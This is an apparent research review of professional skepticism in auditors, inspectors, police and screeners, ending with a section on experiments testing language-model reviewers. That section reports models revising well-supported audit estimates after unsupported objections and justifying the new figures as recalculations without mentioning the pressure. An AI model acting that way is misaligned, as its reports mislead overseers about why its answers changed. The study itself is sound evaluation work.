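Ending the penalty for blanks is simpler, and it makes the 10% flag worth +0.3 to the auditor. But it also makes every other flag worth something to the auditor, including the 2% flag, where inquiry loses the firm money. If Marshall and colleagues are right, auditors already face roughly these payoffs, and the tedium of the extra work and the awkward conversation with the finance director hold them back.

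Under the scheme that fits the firm's interest, supervisors judge a decision by what the auditor knew at the time, giving credit for following up a flag only if its risk was above 3.3%. They would have to estimate that risk without being swayed by the result, which the outcome effect suggests they find hard. All of these schemes change how risky a flag must be before an auditor follows it up, but none makes the auditor better at ranking flags by risk.

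### One reward for costly skepticism

*Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* (Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer, 2022) reports three experiments on what happens when a supervisor rewards costly skepticism. The first, which an earlier working paper describes in detail, involved 112 audit seniors from an international firm. They had almost three years' experience on average, and 26% had never detected a material misstatement.

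Each senior read a scenario in which they were in their first year on the audit of a manufacturer called Madison. Earlier in the year, they had doubted the company's new assumptions about how long its equipment would last. Their extra tests found no misstatement, went over budget and caused friction with the client. Half the seniors then read that their manager had rated this work "Exceeded Expectations". The other half read that the rating was "Met Expectations", which auditors don't consider a reward.

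Next, the auditors examined sales at Madison's sporting goods unit, which had grown by 9%. The financial data fitted that growth, but nonfinancial measures such as the number of customer accounts and employees had fallen by 1%, 21% or 41%, depending on the group. The auditors read that more testing would probably exceed the budget and that managers would react badly to unwarranted tests. The researchers recorded whether each auditor wanted more work before accepting the sales figure.

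| Fall in nonfinancial measures | Unrewarded auditors who wanted more work | Rewarded auditors who wanted more work |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 35% | 45% |
| 21% | 50% | 53% |
| 41% | 70% | 44% |
| All groups | 53% | 47% |

NC State's press release *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors* states that the rewarded auditors were less likely to act on red flags, but over the whole sample the difference was only six percentage points, well within the range of chance. The notable difference was in how the groups responded to severity. Unrewarded auditors were twice as likely to want more work when the fall was 41% as when it was 1%, while rewarded auditors hardly responded to its size.

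This pattern is worse than a general drop in doubt. If we treat a 1% fall as a sound account and a 41% fall as a faulty one, d′, which measures how well the auditors told the two apart, is about 0.9 for the unrewarded auditors and about zero for the rewarded ones. But each group had at most 20 auditors, and the difference between the two patterns is only about 1.6 standard errors. The result needs to be replicated before anyone bases a pay policy on it.

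Rewarded and unrewarded auditors both saw a larger inconsistency as the fall grew, so their skeptical judgment was sound. But seeing a larger inconsistency went with more action only among the unrewarded auditors (a correlation of 0.37, against −0.06 for the rewarded). Rewarded auditors were also less likely to list the problem as something to discuss with their manager (53%, compared with 79% of the unrewarded, when the fall was 41%).

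Noticing a risk may even make it harder to act. Mays Business School's *Spotting Problems vs. Taking Action* (2025) describes two studies by Emily Blum and Richard Hatfield, one of auditors' natural tendencies and one of induced mindsets. In both, the mindset that most helped skeptical judgment differed from the one that most helped skeptical action. Blum and Hatfield argue that people who are alert to risks in the accounts are also alert to the risk of a supervisor's disapproval.

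### Quitting while ahead

Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer attribute their result to risk aversion. Auditors know that supervisors rarely reward skepticism that finds no misstatement, so a reward is a pleasant surprise that they don't expect again. They then have a good rating to protect, and people who are ahead tend to avoid gambles. The researchers call this a "quit while you're ahead" mentality.

Risk aversion of this kind raises the threshold for inquiry, meaning how likely a misstatement must be before the auditor inquires. Suppose an auditor is 2 points up and values a rating at its square root, so that each extra point matters less than the one before. Under the payoffs in the December example, inquiry would leave this auditor with either 5 points or 1. Not inquiring is worth √2, or about 1.41, and inquiry is worth more than that only if the chance of a misstatement is above about 34%.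 An auditor who cared only about the average result would inquire above 25%.

Some of the evidence fits this account. Rewarded auditors expected their manager to rate their next piece of work lower than they rated it themselves, as people would if they thought their luck had run out. Unrewarded auditors tended to expect the opposite.

The evidence that links the reward to lower skepticism is weaker. The researchers asked auditors how they would rank among their peers if they consistently received the evaluation in the case. Rewarded auditors put themselves at 8.7 out of 10 and unrewarded auditors at 4.9. After controlling for the reward, auditors who ranked themselves higher were less likely to want more work. But this question measures neither surprise nor attitude to risk, and imagining a steady run of good evaluations is the opposite of receiving a single lucky one. The researchers also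 didn't assign these beliefs at random, so auditors who ranked themselves higher may have differed in other ways.

The theory also led the researchers to expect a weaker effect when red flags were severe, because a supervisor would be more likely to notice if an auditor ignored one. Instead, the effect was strongest when the red flags were severe. The researchers suggested that auditors thought a severe flag would take more testing and so be more likely to put the audit over budget. That is plausible, but they proposed it only after seeing the result.

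A rival explanation is moral licensing, in which people feel freer to relax after doing something creditable. Bucaro and Estep (2022) found that auditors accepted more aggressive reporting from a client after reporting a serious weakness in its financial controls than after reporting none. A prompt about audit quality removed the effect. In the Madison experiment, both groups had done the creditable thing, so licensing would have to work through the manager's praise, which might assure auditors that they had already proved themselves.

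The second experiment, with 36 auditors and 52 graduate students in accounting, helps to choose between these explanations. The auditors responded as before, but students who received the reward were *more* likely to follow up red flags. If praise gives auditors license to be less skeptical, it should do the same for students. But praise should surprise students less, because they have not worked in a firm where supervisors ignore or punish checks that find nothing, and according to NC State it did not surprise them. This favors the explanation based on expectations, although students and auditors differ in many other ways, and 36 auditors is a small sample.

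In the third experiment, with 71 accounting students, half learned that their supervisor consistently supported costly skepticism. This raised skepticism further. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer report that consistent rewards also made participants less averse to risk.

The December example suggests a simpler reason why a single reward and a consistent policy have different effects. A single reward for an earlier blank doesn't change the expected value of the next inquiry, which is still −0.6 points. If the supervisor gives 1 point for every justified blank, the next inquiry is worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = +1.2. Even a risk-neutral auditor would respond to that, so the benefit of consistent rewards doesn't confirm the risk-aversion theory. Risk aversion is needed only to explain why a single reward would make auditors less skeptical than no reward, which is the least certain of the findings.

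The third experiment is also limited because its participants were students. Consistent rewards are supposed to overcome a reluctance that auditors learn at work, and the students had not yet learned it.

### Rewards when most red flags are false

*Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions* (Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues, 2020) tested consistent rewards on practicing auditors. The auditors dealt with red flags from data analytics, software that searches a company's records for unusual items. Consistent rewards made them respond more skeptically to those flags. This is better evidence that such rewards can work on people who have worked in audit firms than the student experiment was.

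When the software raised more false alarms, however, skepticism was low with or without rewards. If the auditors had trusted the reward and cared about nothing else, the software's record should not have mattered, because a check that found nothing would have earned the same credit either way. They may have doubted that a supervisor would keep praising checks that found nothing, or they may have thought the work pointless.

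They may also have been right. In the December example, investigating a flag with a 2% chance of being real costs the firm more than it saves. An auditor who stops chasing such flags has become less skeptical by the usual measures but is doing the job better. The researchers conclude that firms should adjust their software to raise fewer false alarms, though a higher threshold would also miss more real misstatements.

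Hong and Shields (2022), in *How Do Reward Versus Penalty Framed Incentives Affect Diagnostic Performance in Auditing?*, scored hits and false alarms separately, which none of the experiments described so far did. They used an artificial task with a known right answer. They recruited 196 people online to play the auditor of a company that makes heating and cooling bags for physical therapy and had mistakenly labeled every bag "cooling," including the heating bags. Each ball in a heating bag had a 60% chance of being red and a 40% chance of being white, and in a cooling bag the chances were reversed. Participants looked at 100 bags, estimated the chance that each label was wrong, and decided whether to test the bag.

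The two kinds of bag were equally common, so a bag with as many red balls as white had a 50% chance of a wrong label. With two more red balls than white the chance was 69%, and with four more it was 84%. The best policy was to test whenever red balls outnumbered white ones, and 45 participants always followed it.

The two groups had the same incentives, worded differently. Participants in one would earn $2, plus a $2 bonus if at least two-thirds of their decisions were correct. Participants in the other would earn $4, minus a $2 penalty if more than a third were wrong. False alarms and misses counted equally, so neither group had a reason to favor testing.

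Participants with the reward wording tested more bags. They had a lower threshold for testing and gave slightly higher estimates of the risk. But most of the extra tests were on correctly labeled bags, so false alarms rose and detection did not improve. Hong and Shields had expected the penalty wording to make people more accurate by holding their attention, but it didn't.

The participants were not auditors, and a task with bags of colored balls is very different from examining a set of accounts. The result is still useful evidence because the design could have detected an improvement in discrimination, and none appeared.

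The participants with the bags were working toward a reward they might still earn, while the auditors in the Madison experiment had already received one for something else. This difference may explain why the result also seems to conflict with that experiment, where a reward discouraged follow-up.

### After the reward stops

An auditor who acts more skeptically for a reward has not necessarily become a more skeptical person. To show that rewards changed auditors' dispositions, researchers would have to find that the auditors stayed skeptical with a new client and a supervisor who offered no reward. In the Madison experiment, auditors read about the reward and made their decision in a single session that lasted 34 minutes on average. Their evaluation was also fictional, so the experiment shows how auditors think they should act under a given kind of supervisor, not how they act after years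 under one.

The closest evidence on long-term effects comes from a question about the auditors' own managers. Auditors who were most confident that their managers would reward costly skepticism reported more motivation to be skeptical, even when the fictional manager gave them no reward (8.5 out of 10, against 6.8 for the rest). They were also more likely to ask for extra audit work. Being treated well in the past may have encouraged them, but skeptical auditors may also choose managers who tolerate skepticism, or overrate the managers they have.

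The contrast between auditors and graduate students hints at a lasting change in the other direction. A few years at a firm may turn people who respond well to a reward into people who stop once they have one because, according to the researchers, they learn what to expect from supervisors. That expectation can last for years, but it can disappear once a new supervisor proves it wrong, so a firm would find it much easier to change than a temperament.

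In two experiments on complex estimates, Ko et al. found that rewards increased skepticism among extrinsically motivated auditors, who work largely for external returns, but not among auditors with more intrinsic motivation, who find the work itself worthwhile. For the extrinsically motivated auditors, tangible rewards worked better than intangible ones.

Auditors whose incentives favor one conclusion may benefit more from a reminder of their intrinsic motivation than from a bonus. Zhou studied such auditors in *Mitigating the Influence of Motivated Reasoning on Auditor Judgment* (2018, last revised February 2026). When Zhou drew their attention to their intrinsic motivation, they considered more of the evidence against the favored conclusion.

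### Which supervisors reward a blank

If rewards work because they are consistent, firms need supervisors who reward skepticism consistently. NC State's *How to Build a Team of ‘Appropriately Skeptical’ Financial Statement Auditors* describes Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer's survey of 127 supervisors. Each supervisor rated a junior auditor who had noticed that sales and nonfinancial measures didn't match. The junior went over budget and strained relations with the client, only to learn that the company had moved some operations overseas and that the sales figure was correct.

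The researchers examined 19 characteristics of the supervisors and found three that were strongly associated with a good rating for the junior. Supervisors who gave good ratings tended to suspend judgment, which is one of the six traits on the Hurtt scale. They had also been rewarded for skepticism themselves and had worked in teams where junior and senior staff consulted each other.

The first of these is doubtful. With 19 characteristics tested, about one would pass the usual test of significance by chance. In the earlier working paper, which also surveyed 127 supervisors, neither the total Hurtt score nor the supervisors' own history of rewards for costly skepticism made a difference. In both versions of the paper, supervisors gave better ratings if they had worked in consultative teams, or if they expected their own audit partner to approve of the junior's inquiry.

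That gives partners a good deal of influence over what happens to a junior who spends a day on a false alarm. NTU's *Restoring Trust* (2026), a summary of new research, reports that audit firms have changed how they evaluate, promote and pay partners, whose promotion and job security now depend more on audit quality. Partners whose careers depend on quality have more reason to welcome an inquiry that finds nothing, but they are also responsible for the budget. In a survey that Schaefer and Brazel summarize, auditors reported that inspections and reviews of their work made them more skeptical, while tight time budgets and excessive documentation made them less so.

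## Field records and detection tests of inspectors

Factory auditors, restaurant inspectors, police officers and airport screeners, like financial auditors, have to decide whether to accept what they see or look harder. In some of these occupations, records of thousands of inspections show how people's findings vary over ordinary working days. In others, researchers have tested people on items with known answers, which let the researchers count false alarms as well as hits.

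### Training and experience in factory audits

Companies that buy clothes, toys and electronics from foreign factories hire social auditors to check working conditions there. In 2012, a fire at a factory in Pakistan killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. Weeks earlier, auditors had certified that the factory met a standard that forbids both.

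*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all carried out by one large auditing firm between 2004 and 2009. The auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit. The researchers compared each factory's audits with one another, so lasting differences between factories don't explain the results. The firm chose auditors mainly for their languages and availability, so it is less likely to have sent its best-trained people to the worst factories.

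Teams reported about 0.14 more violations for each additional in-house course that their most-trained member had taken, or about one more violation for every seven courses. The courses taught specific skills, such as interpreting national labor law and detecting manipulated payroll records. A graduate degree made no detectable difference.

Teams with longer-serving members also reported more violations, but the gain from each extra year shrank. The published coefficients imply that five years' service instead of one raised the count by roughly 20%, and ten years instead of five by only about 5%. Managers told Short and colleagues that experienced auditors learn techniques such as how to detect child labor when no children are present. Experienced auditors may also be more willing to leave trivial violations out of their reports. If so, the smaller gains could reflect better judgment as easily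 as fading attention.

Factors unrelated to skill also affected how many violations teams reported. Teams reported 4% fewer if one member had audited the factory before, and 8% fewer if the factory or its agent, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit. All-female teams reported 6% more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams reported 7% more. This might reflect a difference in diligence, but the teams with women may instead have had better evidence. Auditors told the researchers that female workers, who are the majority in many such factories, speak more openly to women.

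### The last kitchen and the time of day

Ibanez and Toffel, in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, studied 12,017 food-safety inspections in Alaska, Camden County in New Jersey and Lake County in Illinois. They compared visits by the same inspector to the same establishment. Inspectors cited 2.4 violations per visit on average.

Inspectors cited about 8% more violations if the previous place they visited had clearly got worse since its last inspection. A clear improvement there had no detectable effect. One kitchen's decline is hardly evidence about the next kitchen, so the inspectors became stricter without relevant new information. They cited violations at a faster pace at the second place but didn't stay noticeably longer.

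Long days had the opposite effect. Each hour an inspector had already spent inspecting that day reduced citations by 3.7%, which compounds to about 14% after four hours. Visits also got shorter as the day went on. When a visit might run past the inspector's usual finishing time, the inspector cited 5% fewer violations and spent 4.3% less time on site.

| Circumstance | Study | Violations reported |
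|---|---|---|
| One more training course | Short and colleagues | 2% more |
| Someone on the team has audited the factory before | Short and colleagues | 4% fewer |
| The factory or its agent pays | Short and colleagues | 8% fewer |
| The inspector has visited the establishment before | Ibanez and Toffel | 11% fewer |
| One more violation at the previous place visited | Ibanez and Toffel | 1.7% more |
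| The previous place had clearly got worse | Ibanez and Toffel | 8% more |
| One more hour of inspecting that day | Ibanez and Toffel | 3.7% fewer |
| The visit may run past the end of the shift | Ibanez and Toffel | 5% fewer |

Inspectors who were about to run late cited fewer noncritical violations, such as improper use of gloves, but their citations of critical violations, which contribute more directly to illness, did not detectably fall. They may have sensibly saved time by skipping the checks that mattered least. Hours of earlier work reduced citations of both kinds, although the evidence was weaker for critical violations.

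Ibanez and Toffel estimate that inspectors would cite 11% more violations if the effects of the daily schedule disappeared and the effects of the previous visit doubled, and that this would prevent about 56,000 hospitalizations a year in the United States. The hospitalization estimate relies on a study of Los Angeles restaurants in which a 5% improvement in compliance scores was associated with 20% fewer hospitalizations. It falls to about 28,000 if the newly cited violations are half as dangerous as the ones inspectors cite now. Doubling the effect of the previous visit would also make inspectors harsher on one kitchen because of what they found in another, which is an improvement only if they never cite a violation that isn't there.

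### What a longer list means

It is fairly safe to assume that every citation for a locked exit or a broken sink is correct, because the inspector needs evidence and the owner can dispute the citation. If every citation is correct, the false-alarm rate is zero, and a longer list of violations at the same place means a higher hit rate. The assumption is less safe where a rule calls for judgment, and the extra citations on a longer list may be false alarms.

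Short and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only the kinds of violation that the auditing firm said its staff interpret the same way everywhere. But neither they nor Ibanez and Toffel had a complete list of the violations present, so they couldn't calculate a hit rate or d′.

The number of violations an inspector reports also depends on how the inspected business behaves. Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, examined 426,831 inspections of 60,976 Florida restaurants by 358 inspectors. Inspectors new to a restaurant reported 27% more violations than inspectors who had been there before. The number dropped sharply on the new inspector's second visit.

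Jin and Lee give two reasons why new inspectors report more violations. First, a restaurant whose inspector always checks the sinks will keep them clean, so that inspector finds fewer faults on the next visit, even after looking just as hard. A replacement who cares more about refrigerators then finds the faults that the restaurant has neglected. Second, inspectors seem to pay less attention once they know a restaurant. After allowing for inspectors' different criteria, Jin and Lee found that a new inspector still reported 13–18% more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit, and they attribute most of this gap to attention.

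They thought it unlikely that restaurants were winning inspectors over. Only 1.6% of regular inspections led to a fine, a separate branch of the agency set the amount, and a restaurant that wanted to bribe an inspector would have had reason to do so on the first visit.

Florida requires at least 120 hours of training in an inspector's first year, yet inspectors still differed widely in how many violations they found. They found an average of 7.9 violations per inspection, and after allowing for differences between restaurants, the estimated effects of individual inspectors ranged from about 6 violations below a common baseline to 16 above it. More uniform training might narrow this range, but it wouldn't stop an inspector's attention from declining on later visits. Rotating inspectors would address both problems.

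Improvement in conditions after an inspection is a more useful measure than the number of violations listed. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied thousands of factory audits and found more improvement where auditors were highly trained, especially if the program took a cooperative approach to the factory. So the extra training probably did more than lengthen reports, and it seems to have worked best without open suspicion.

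### Police officers and the presumption of guilt

Experiments on police investigators avoid the problem of not knowing the truth because the researchers know who is lying. In *He's guilty!* (Meissner and Kassin, 2002), 44 investigators from Florida and Ontario watched interviews with people who denied having committed a mock crime, some of whom were guilty. Forty students, half of them trained in detecting deception, judged the same interviews. Neither training nor experience made people better at distinguishing true denials from false ones, but both appeared to make them more likely to say the suspect was lying.

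This result does not show whether the investigators were biased toward seeing lies or toward seeing guilt. A guilty person who denies a crime is lying, so both biases produce the same answers. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005), in *I’d Know a False Confession if I Saw One*, separated the two by using confessions, since a person who confesses falsely is lying but innocent.

The researchers recorded male prison inmates confessing to the crimes they were imprisoned for and making up confessions to crimes committed by other inmates. From these they chose five true and five false confessions, each from a different man. Fifty-seven investigators, with 11 years' experience on average, and 61 students judged whether each man was guilty.

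| | Students | Investigators |
|---|---|---|
| True confessions judged true | 63% | 64% |
| False confessions judged true | 46% | 67% |
| Correct judgments | 59% | 48% |
| Average confidence, out of 10 | 6.2 | 7.4 |

The investigators believed false confessions about as often as true ones, which gives a d′ of about −0.1, no better than guessing. The students' d′ was about 0.4. The investigators readily believed statements that pointed to guilt, so they did not simply doubt whatever they heard. An auditor with the same leaning might doubt the finance director's every explanation but accept a resentful former employee's accusation without checking it.

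The 33 investigators trained in detecting deception, interviewing and interrogation believed more of the false confessions than the other investigators did (a correlation of 0.27), as did those with more years in the police (0.37). More experienced investigators were also less accurate overall. These correlations come from only 57 people and ten confessions, and officers who seek out such training may already have differed from those who don't. But Kassin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who learned the Reid technique, a widely taught method of reading suspects' behavior, became less accurate and more confident than people who had not learned it.

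In a second experiment, Kassin and colleagues told participants that half the confessions were true and half were false. The investigators stopped leaning toward guilt, but they did not become more accurate or less confident.

Whether participants could see the men affected their accuracy more than the instruction did. Those who only heard the confessions judged 59% correctly, compared with 48% for those who also saw the men. The students who only listened were the most accurate group, at 64%. Police officers often learn to look for signs of lying in posture and gaze, and these signs seem to have misled participants.

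A presumption of guilt can also affect later evidence. The psychologist Steve Charman found that the more strongly officers believed in a suspect's guilt, the more incriminating they found later ambiguous evidence, according to FIU News (2018). An officer who treats each new item as independent support will become more certain than the evidence warrants. In *Behavioral confirmation in the interrogation room*, interrogators who expected guilt behaved differently toward suspects, and neutral listeners judged those suspects to be more defensive and somewhat more guilty. This gives some support to an objection the IAASB heard against a suspicious mindset, that managers who sense suspicion may become less forthcoming.

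### When targets are rare

The police interviews in these experiments included many liars, but airport screeners and radiologists mostly examine bags and images with nothing wrong in them. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women. Laboratory searches, by contrast, traditionally have a target in half the trials.

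People miss more targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the prevalence effect. In an artificial baggage-screening task, people missed targets four times as often when the share of bags containing one was cut from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport security officers also show the effect, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

Much of the effect comes from a change in the threshold for calling a bag suspicious. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports in its review of the research that hit rates and false-alarm rates fall together, and that people declare a bag safe sooner. This can happen even if their skill hasn't changed.

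The checker in the earlier sales example, who had a d′ of 1.53 before any course, shows how. Suppose this checker wants only to be right as often as possible. If half the entries are faulty, the best threshold is midway between the two bell curves, and the checker catches 78% of the faulty entries. If only 5% are faulty, there are 19 sound entries for each faulty one, so even a rather suspicious entry is probably sound. The best threshold is then much higher:

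threshold = d′/2 + ln(19)/d′ = 0.77 + 1.92 = 2.69

That is 2.69 standard deviations above the average sound entry. The checker now catches only 12% of the faulty entries and wrongly flags 0.4% of the sound ones.

This policy is right only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If a miss is 19 times as bad, its severity exactly offsets the rarity of weapons, and the best threshold moves back to the midpoint. A screener who treats the two errors as equally bad will miss most weapons, even though they judge nearly every bag correctly.

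The threshold is only part of the explanation. Eye-tracking studies in the same review found that people also look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare, and a screener who never looks at a knife will miss it at any threshold.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways that the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues tried to reduce the effect. They had pairs of people search together, forced people to respond more slowly, and mixed in other targets that appeared more often. The only approach that helped people detect more rare targets was to give them short bursts of trials in which targets were common and they learned whether they had been right. False alarms also rose, so the bursts seem to have lowered people's threshold for reporting a target.

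*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting extra targets among the real breast screening images improved sensitivity no more than double screening did. Rewards may also help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when targets carried unequal rewards rather than equal ones, though how often a target appeared still mattered more than its reward.

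The clearest gain in discrimination came from teaching people what safe bags contain. In the four experiments of *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training*, novices learned to recognize 14 categories of permitted items and then searched simulated baggage. Someone who can quickly recognize a hairdryer and an umbrella has fewer items left to examine, and doesn't need to know in advance what a weapon will look like. Professional screeners may gain less, since the participants were beginners in a simulation.

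An audit course could copy the idea by teaching the ordinary reasons for large year-end sales, much as the invented documents course taught what the paperwork behind a real sale looks like.

### The questioning attitude in nuclear plants

Nuclear workers have a duty much like the auditor's duty to keep a questioning mind. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2011 policy statement on safety culture lists a "questioning attitude" as one of nine traits. People with this attitude avoid complacency and keep challenging existing conditions and activities to find discrepancies before they lead to an error. This applies to everyone whose work affects safety, from maintenance staff to managers. For example, a technician who finds a valve in an unexpected position should stop and ask why, even if the work order doesn't mention it.

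The policy statement sets expectations but is not a binding rule. The commission's inspectors assess the attitude indirectly. After they find a deficiency at a plant, they ask what contributed to it, and possible answers include complacency and a failure to stop when conditions were uncertain. As with failed audits, assessors therefore look for a lack of this attitude mainly where something has already gone wrong.

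Jin and Lee cite a 1989 study by Feinstein that found large differences between nuclear plant inspectors, including some who underperformed. A plant's record of lapses therefore depends partly on who inspected it.

A fair test of training in the questioning attitude would put trained and untrained crews through the same simulator sessions, some with a real fault and others with a strange reading that has a harmless cause.

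### Where auditing differs

The prevalence effect is a reason to expect lower hit rates in real audits than in experiments, where errors are more common. If auditors respond to rarity as baggage screeners do, they will flag smaller shares of both sound and misstated items at work. They would then raise fewer false alarms than the laboratory rates imply, but miss more misstatements. Researchers could test this by hiding the three aggressive items from Teye's laboratory experiment among 140 sound ones instead of 11.

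The findings from Florida restaurants suggest another problem that a single laboratory session can't reproduce. Managers who have dealt with the same auditors for years can learn which balances they test and keep those in order. A new audit team might therefore find more at first without being more skeptical than the old one. But it would also know less about the business, which matters more when auditing complicated accounts than when inspecting a kitchen.

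The police experiments are harder to apply to auditors. The investigators judged a recording of about five minutes and could not check any part of the story. An auditor who doubts the finance director can ask for the delivery note, so being bad at reading people does less damage, unless the auditor relies on those readings to decide whom to check.

Auditing also differs from baggage screening because its questions don't always have a definite answer at the time. A bag either contains a knife or doesn't, but the adequacy of a 2% allowance for bad debts is partly a matter of opinion until the customers pay or fail to. Wolfe's bursts of common targets depended on immediate feedback. An audit firm could give such feedback on practice files with planted errors, but not on most of its real work, where a misstatement that everyone accepted may never come to light.

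## Tests of how language models doubt the work they review

A reviewer model is a language model (the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) used to check work done by a person or another model. Its prompt contains the work, any accompanying evidence, and instructions on what to look for. The model returns a verdict, often with a list of faults, an explanation or a correction.

Reviewer models are in some ways easier to test than auditors. A researcher can give a model the same accounts twice with one sentence changed, and neither practice nor fatigue can explain a difference in the answers. But if a test uses only six cases, even thousands of answers don't show how the model would review other cases.

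### Estimates with and without documents

In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, Wang (2026) gave models the job of a senior associate on an audit team. The experiment covered twelve settings, each combining a model with a set amount of reasoning, the text a model works through before it answers. Five settings used OpenAI's GPT-6 models (Astra, Luna and three versions of Sol), three used Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku), and four used the openly available Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8.

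The client was a fictional manufacturer whose managers had recorded smaller allowances and reserves than the audit team expected. In one case, they had set aside $850,000 for bad debts, while last year's rates implied $1.9 million to $2 million. A smaller allowance raises profit, so the higher figure is more conservative. Wang scored each estimate on a scale from management's figure (0%) to the midpoint of the team's expected range (100%). In this case, an estimate of $1.18 million would score 30%.

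In half the trials, the model saw only management's explanation, and every GPT-6 setting averaged 100%, while the others averaged between 83% and 97%. In the other half, the model also saw a signed agreement, a schedule of events after the year end and an approval memo, all supporting the explanation. Estimates moved toward management's figure by 70 points for Astra, 49 for Opus and 10 for Haiku. Only Qwen without reasoning showed no detectable change.

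So the models' doubt followed the evidence, at least in direction. The 100% score is harder to interpret, because the prompt stated the team's expectation and a model could reach that score by repeating the number. Varying the stated expectation while keeping the company's other figures the same would test this.

Wang defined no correct estimate for any case, so the study measures how far estimates moved, not whether they became more accurate. Its results therefore can't show which model conceded the right amount. Astra came closer to the right answer than Haiku if the documents fully justified management's figure, but Haiku came closer if they were worthless.

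### Objections without new evidence

Each model then received its own answer back with an objection that the estimate was too high or too low. The objector asked the model to reconsider but offered no further information or documents. The objector was the partner in charge of the audit, a fellow senior associate, a senior associate from another firm who was reviewing the audit, or the client's chief financial officer (CFO). As a control, Wang asked the model in neutral terms to confirm its answer or revise it if appropriate. Wang ran 9,050 trials using several variants of these messages.

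Under the auditing standards, a client's unsupported opinion should carry no weight. A partner's comment is a legitimate part of supervision, but it adds no evidence about the balance either. Models often change their answers when a user disputes them, so one might expect all four objectors to succeed.

The partner's objection moved some estimates in all twelve settings, and in nine it had detectably more effect on average than the neutral message. The fellow associate and the outside reviewer each moved some estimates in eleven settings, with a detectable average effect in seven. After a correction for running twelve tests, the associate's effect was detectable in three settings instead of seven. The CFO had much less success. When the CFO called the estimate too high, the GPT-6 settings, Opus and Sonnet never lowered it in 252 trials, while Haiku lowered it in about a third of its trials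 and Qwen in about a quarter.

The table gives the share of estimates that changed in seven of the settings, with 36 trials behind each percentage.

| Setting | Partner: "too high" | Partner: "too low" | Outside reviewer: "too high" | Outside reviewer: "too low" | CFO: "too high" | CFO: "too low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol, low reasoning | 0% | 36% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 6% |
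| GPT-6 Luna | 17% | 94% | 0% | 31% | 0% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 44% | 6% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 75% | 100% | 14% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 94% | 100% | 64% | 81% | 42% | 33% |
| Gemma 4, no reasoning | 100% | 100% | 94% | 100% | 0% | 6% |

Wang included the outside reviewer to test whether the models defer only to members of their own firm. The outsider did not move estimates detectably less than the fellow associate did in any setting. The models seem to respond to whether the objector has a stake in the result. It is sensible to consider this when weighing an opinion, but it doesn't explain why a bare opinion should move a well-supported estimate at all.

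In the older experiments that Wang reviews, an instruction from a superior made human auditors more willing to sign off on a misstated balance, but peer pressure had no significant effect. Clients also swayed auditors to some extent. These results are only loosely comparable with Wang's, because no auditors took Wang's test and the older experiments used different cases and kinds of pressure.

When a model changed its estimate, it usually justified the new figure in writing by recalculating it from the case materials, and mentioned the objector only in a minority of cases. An inspector reading the file would see a reasoned revision and no sign that a partner's unsupported remark had prompted it. This is a serious problem when two reviewers are supposed to provide independent checks, because their agreement may reflect only one person's opinion. Wang suggests instructing models to treat an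 objection without evidence as a request for evidence, but did not test the instruction.

### Caution in one direction

When the partner objected, the GPT-6 settings and Opus changed their estimates almost only toward the more conservative figure, while Sonnet, Haiku, Gemma and Qwen with reasoning moved in both directions. Neither model size nor the amount of reasoning explained the difference between the two groups. The first group had small exceptions: Luna changed 17% of its estimates when the partner called them too high, and Opus changed 11%. Opus changed the same share after the neutral message, so the objection may not have caused those changes.

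An auditor who readily raises an allowance but won't lower it only partly resembles one with presumptive doubt. In the earlier arithmetic, a more suspicious auditor needed more support but gave each piece the same weight. Starting with more suspicion doesn't justify responding to a message that contains no evidence. If the partner's opinion counts as evidence because partners know more, it should also count when the partner thinks the estimate is too high.

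Under the one-way settings, the model instead gave the same kind of remark different weight depending on its direction. This resembles the imbalance in paragraph 42 of the revised fraud standard, which warns auditors only against being too easy on management. Even if an understated allowance does investors more harm than an overstated one, that is a weak reason for the different weights, because it was equally true when the model made its first estimate, and the partner's objection didn't change it.

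When estimates in these settings rose, they usually returned to about the team's expectation and seldom went beyond it. In the GPT-6 settings, estimates had moved away from the expectation mainly in the trials with documents, so much of this rise probably reversed an adjustment the model had made because of the documents. In those cases, an unsupported objection outweighed three pieces of evidence that the model had already taken into account. Wang warns that if a firm's reviewers ask only whether estimates are too low, these models will become more cautious and do more audit work than the account needs.

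### Hints of a promotion or a job

In some trials, the partner added that the model was the leading candidate for promotion, or the CFO mentioned a job opening at the client and praised the model's work. Wang compared these hints with irrelevant remarks of similar length, such as a note that a meeting time had changed. The hints reduced movement toward the objector's position by 5.8 points on average. The share of trials in which the model referred the matter to a superior rose by 41 percentage points, and the share in which it named a threat to independence rose by 59 points.

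Both hints contained praise, so the career prospects may have had little to do with the drop in movement. In an early version of the experiment, a remark that the working papers were in good order made models less likely to yield even without a hint.

Nelson distinguishes skeptical judgment from skeptical action, and Opus and Sonnet differed much more in action. After the CFO hinted at a job, Opus named a threat to independence in every rationale and referred the matter upward in 97% of trials. Sonnet named a threat in 89% of its rationales but referred the matter in only 19% of trials. A test that scored only what the models wrote about independence would rate them almost equally.

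### Accounts with known errors

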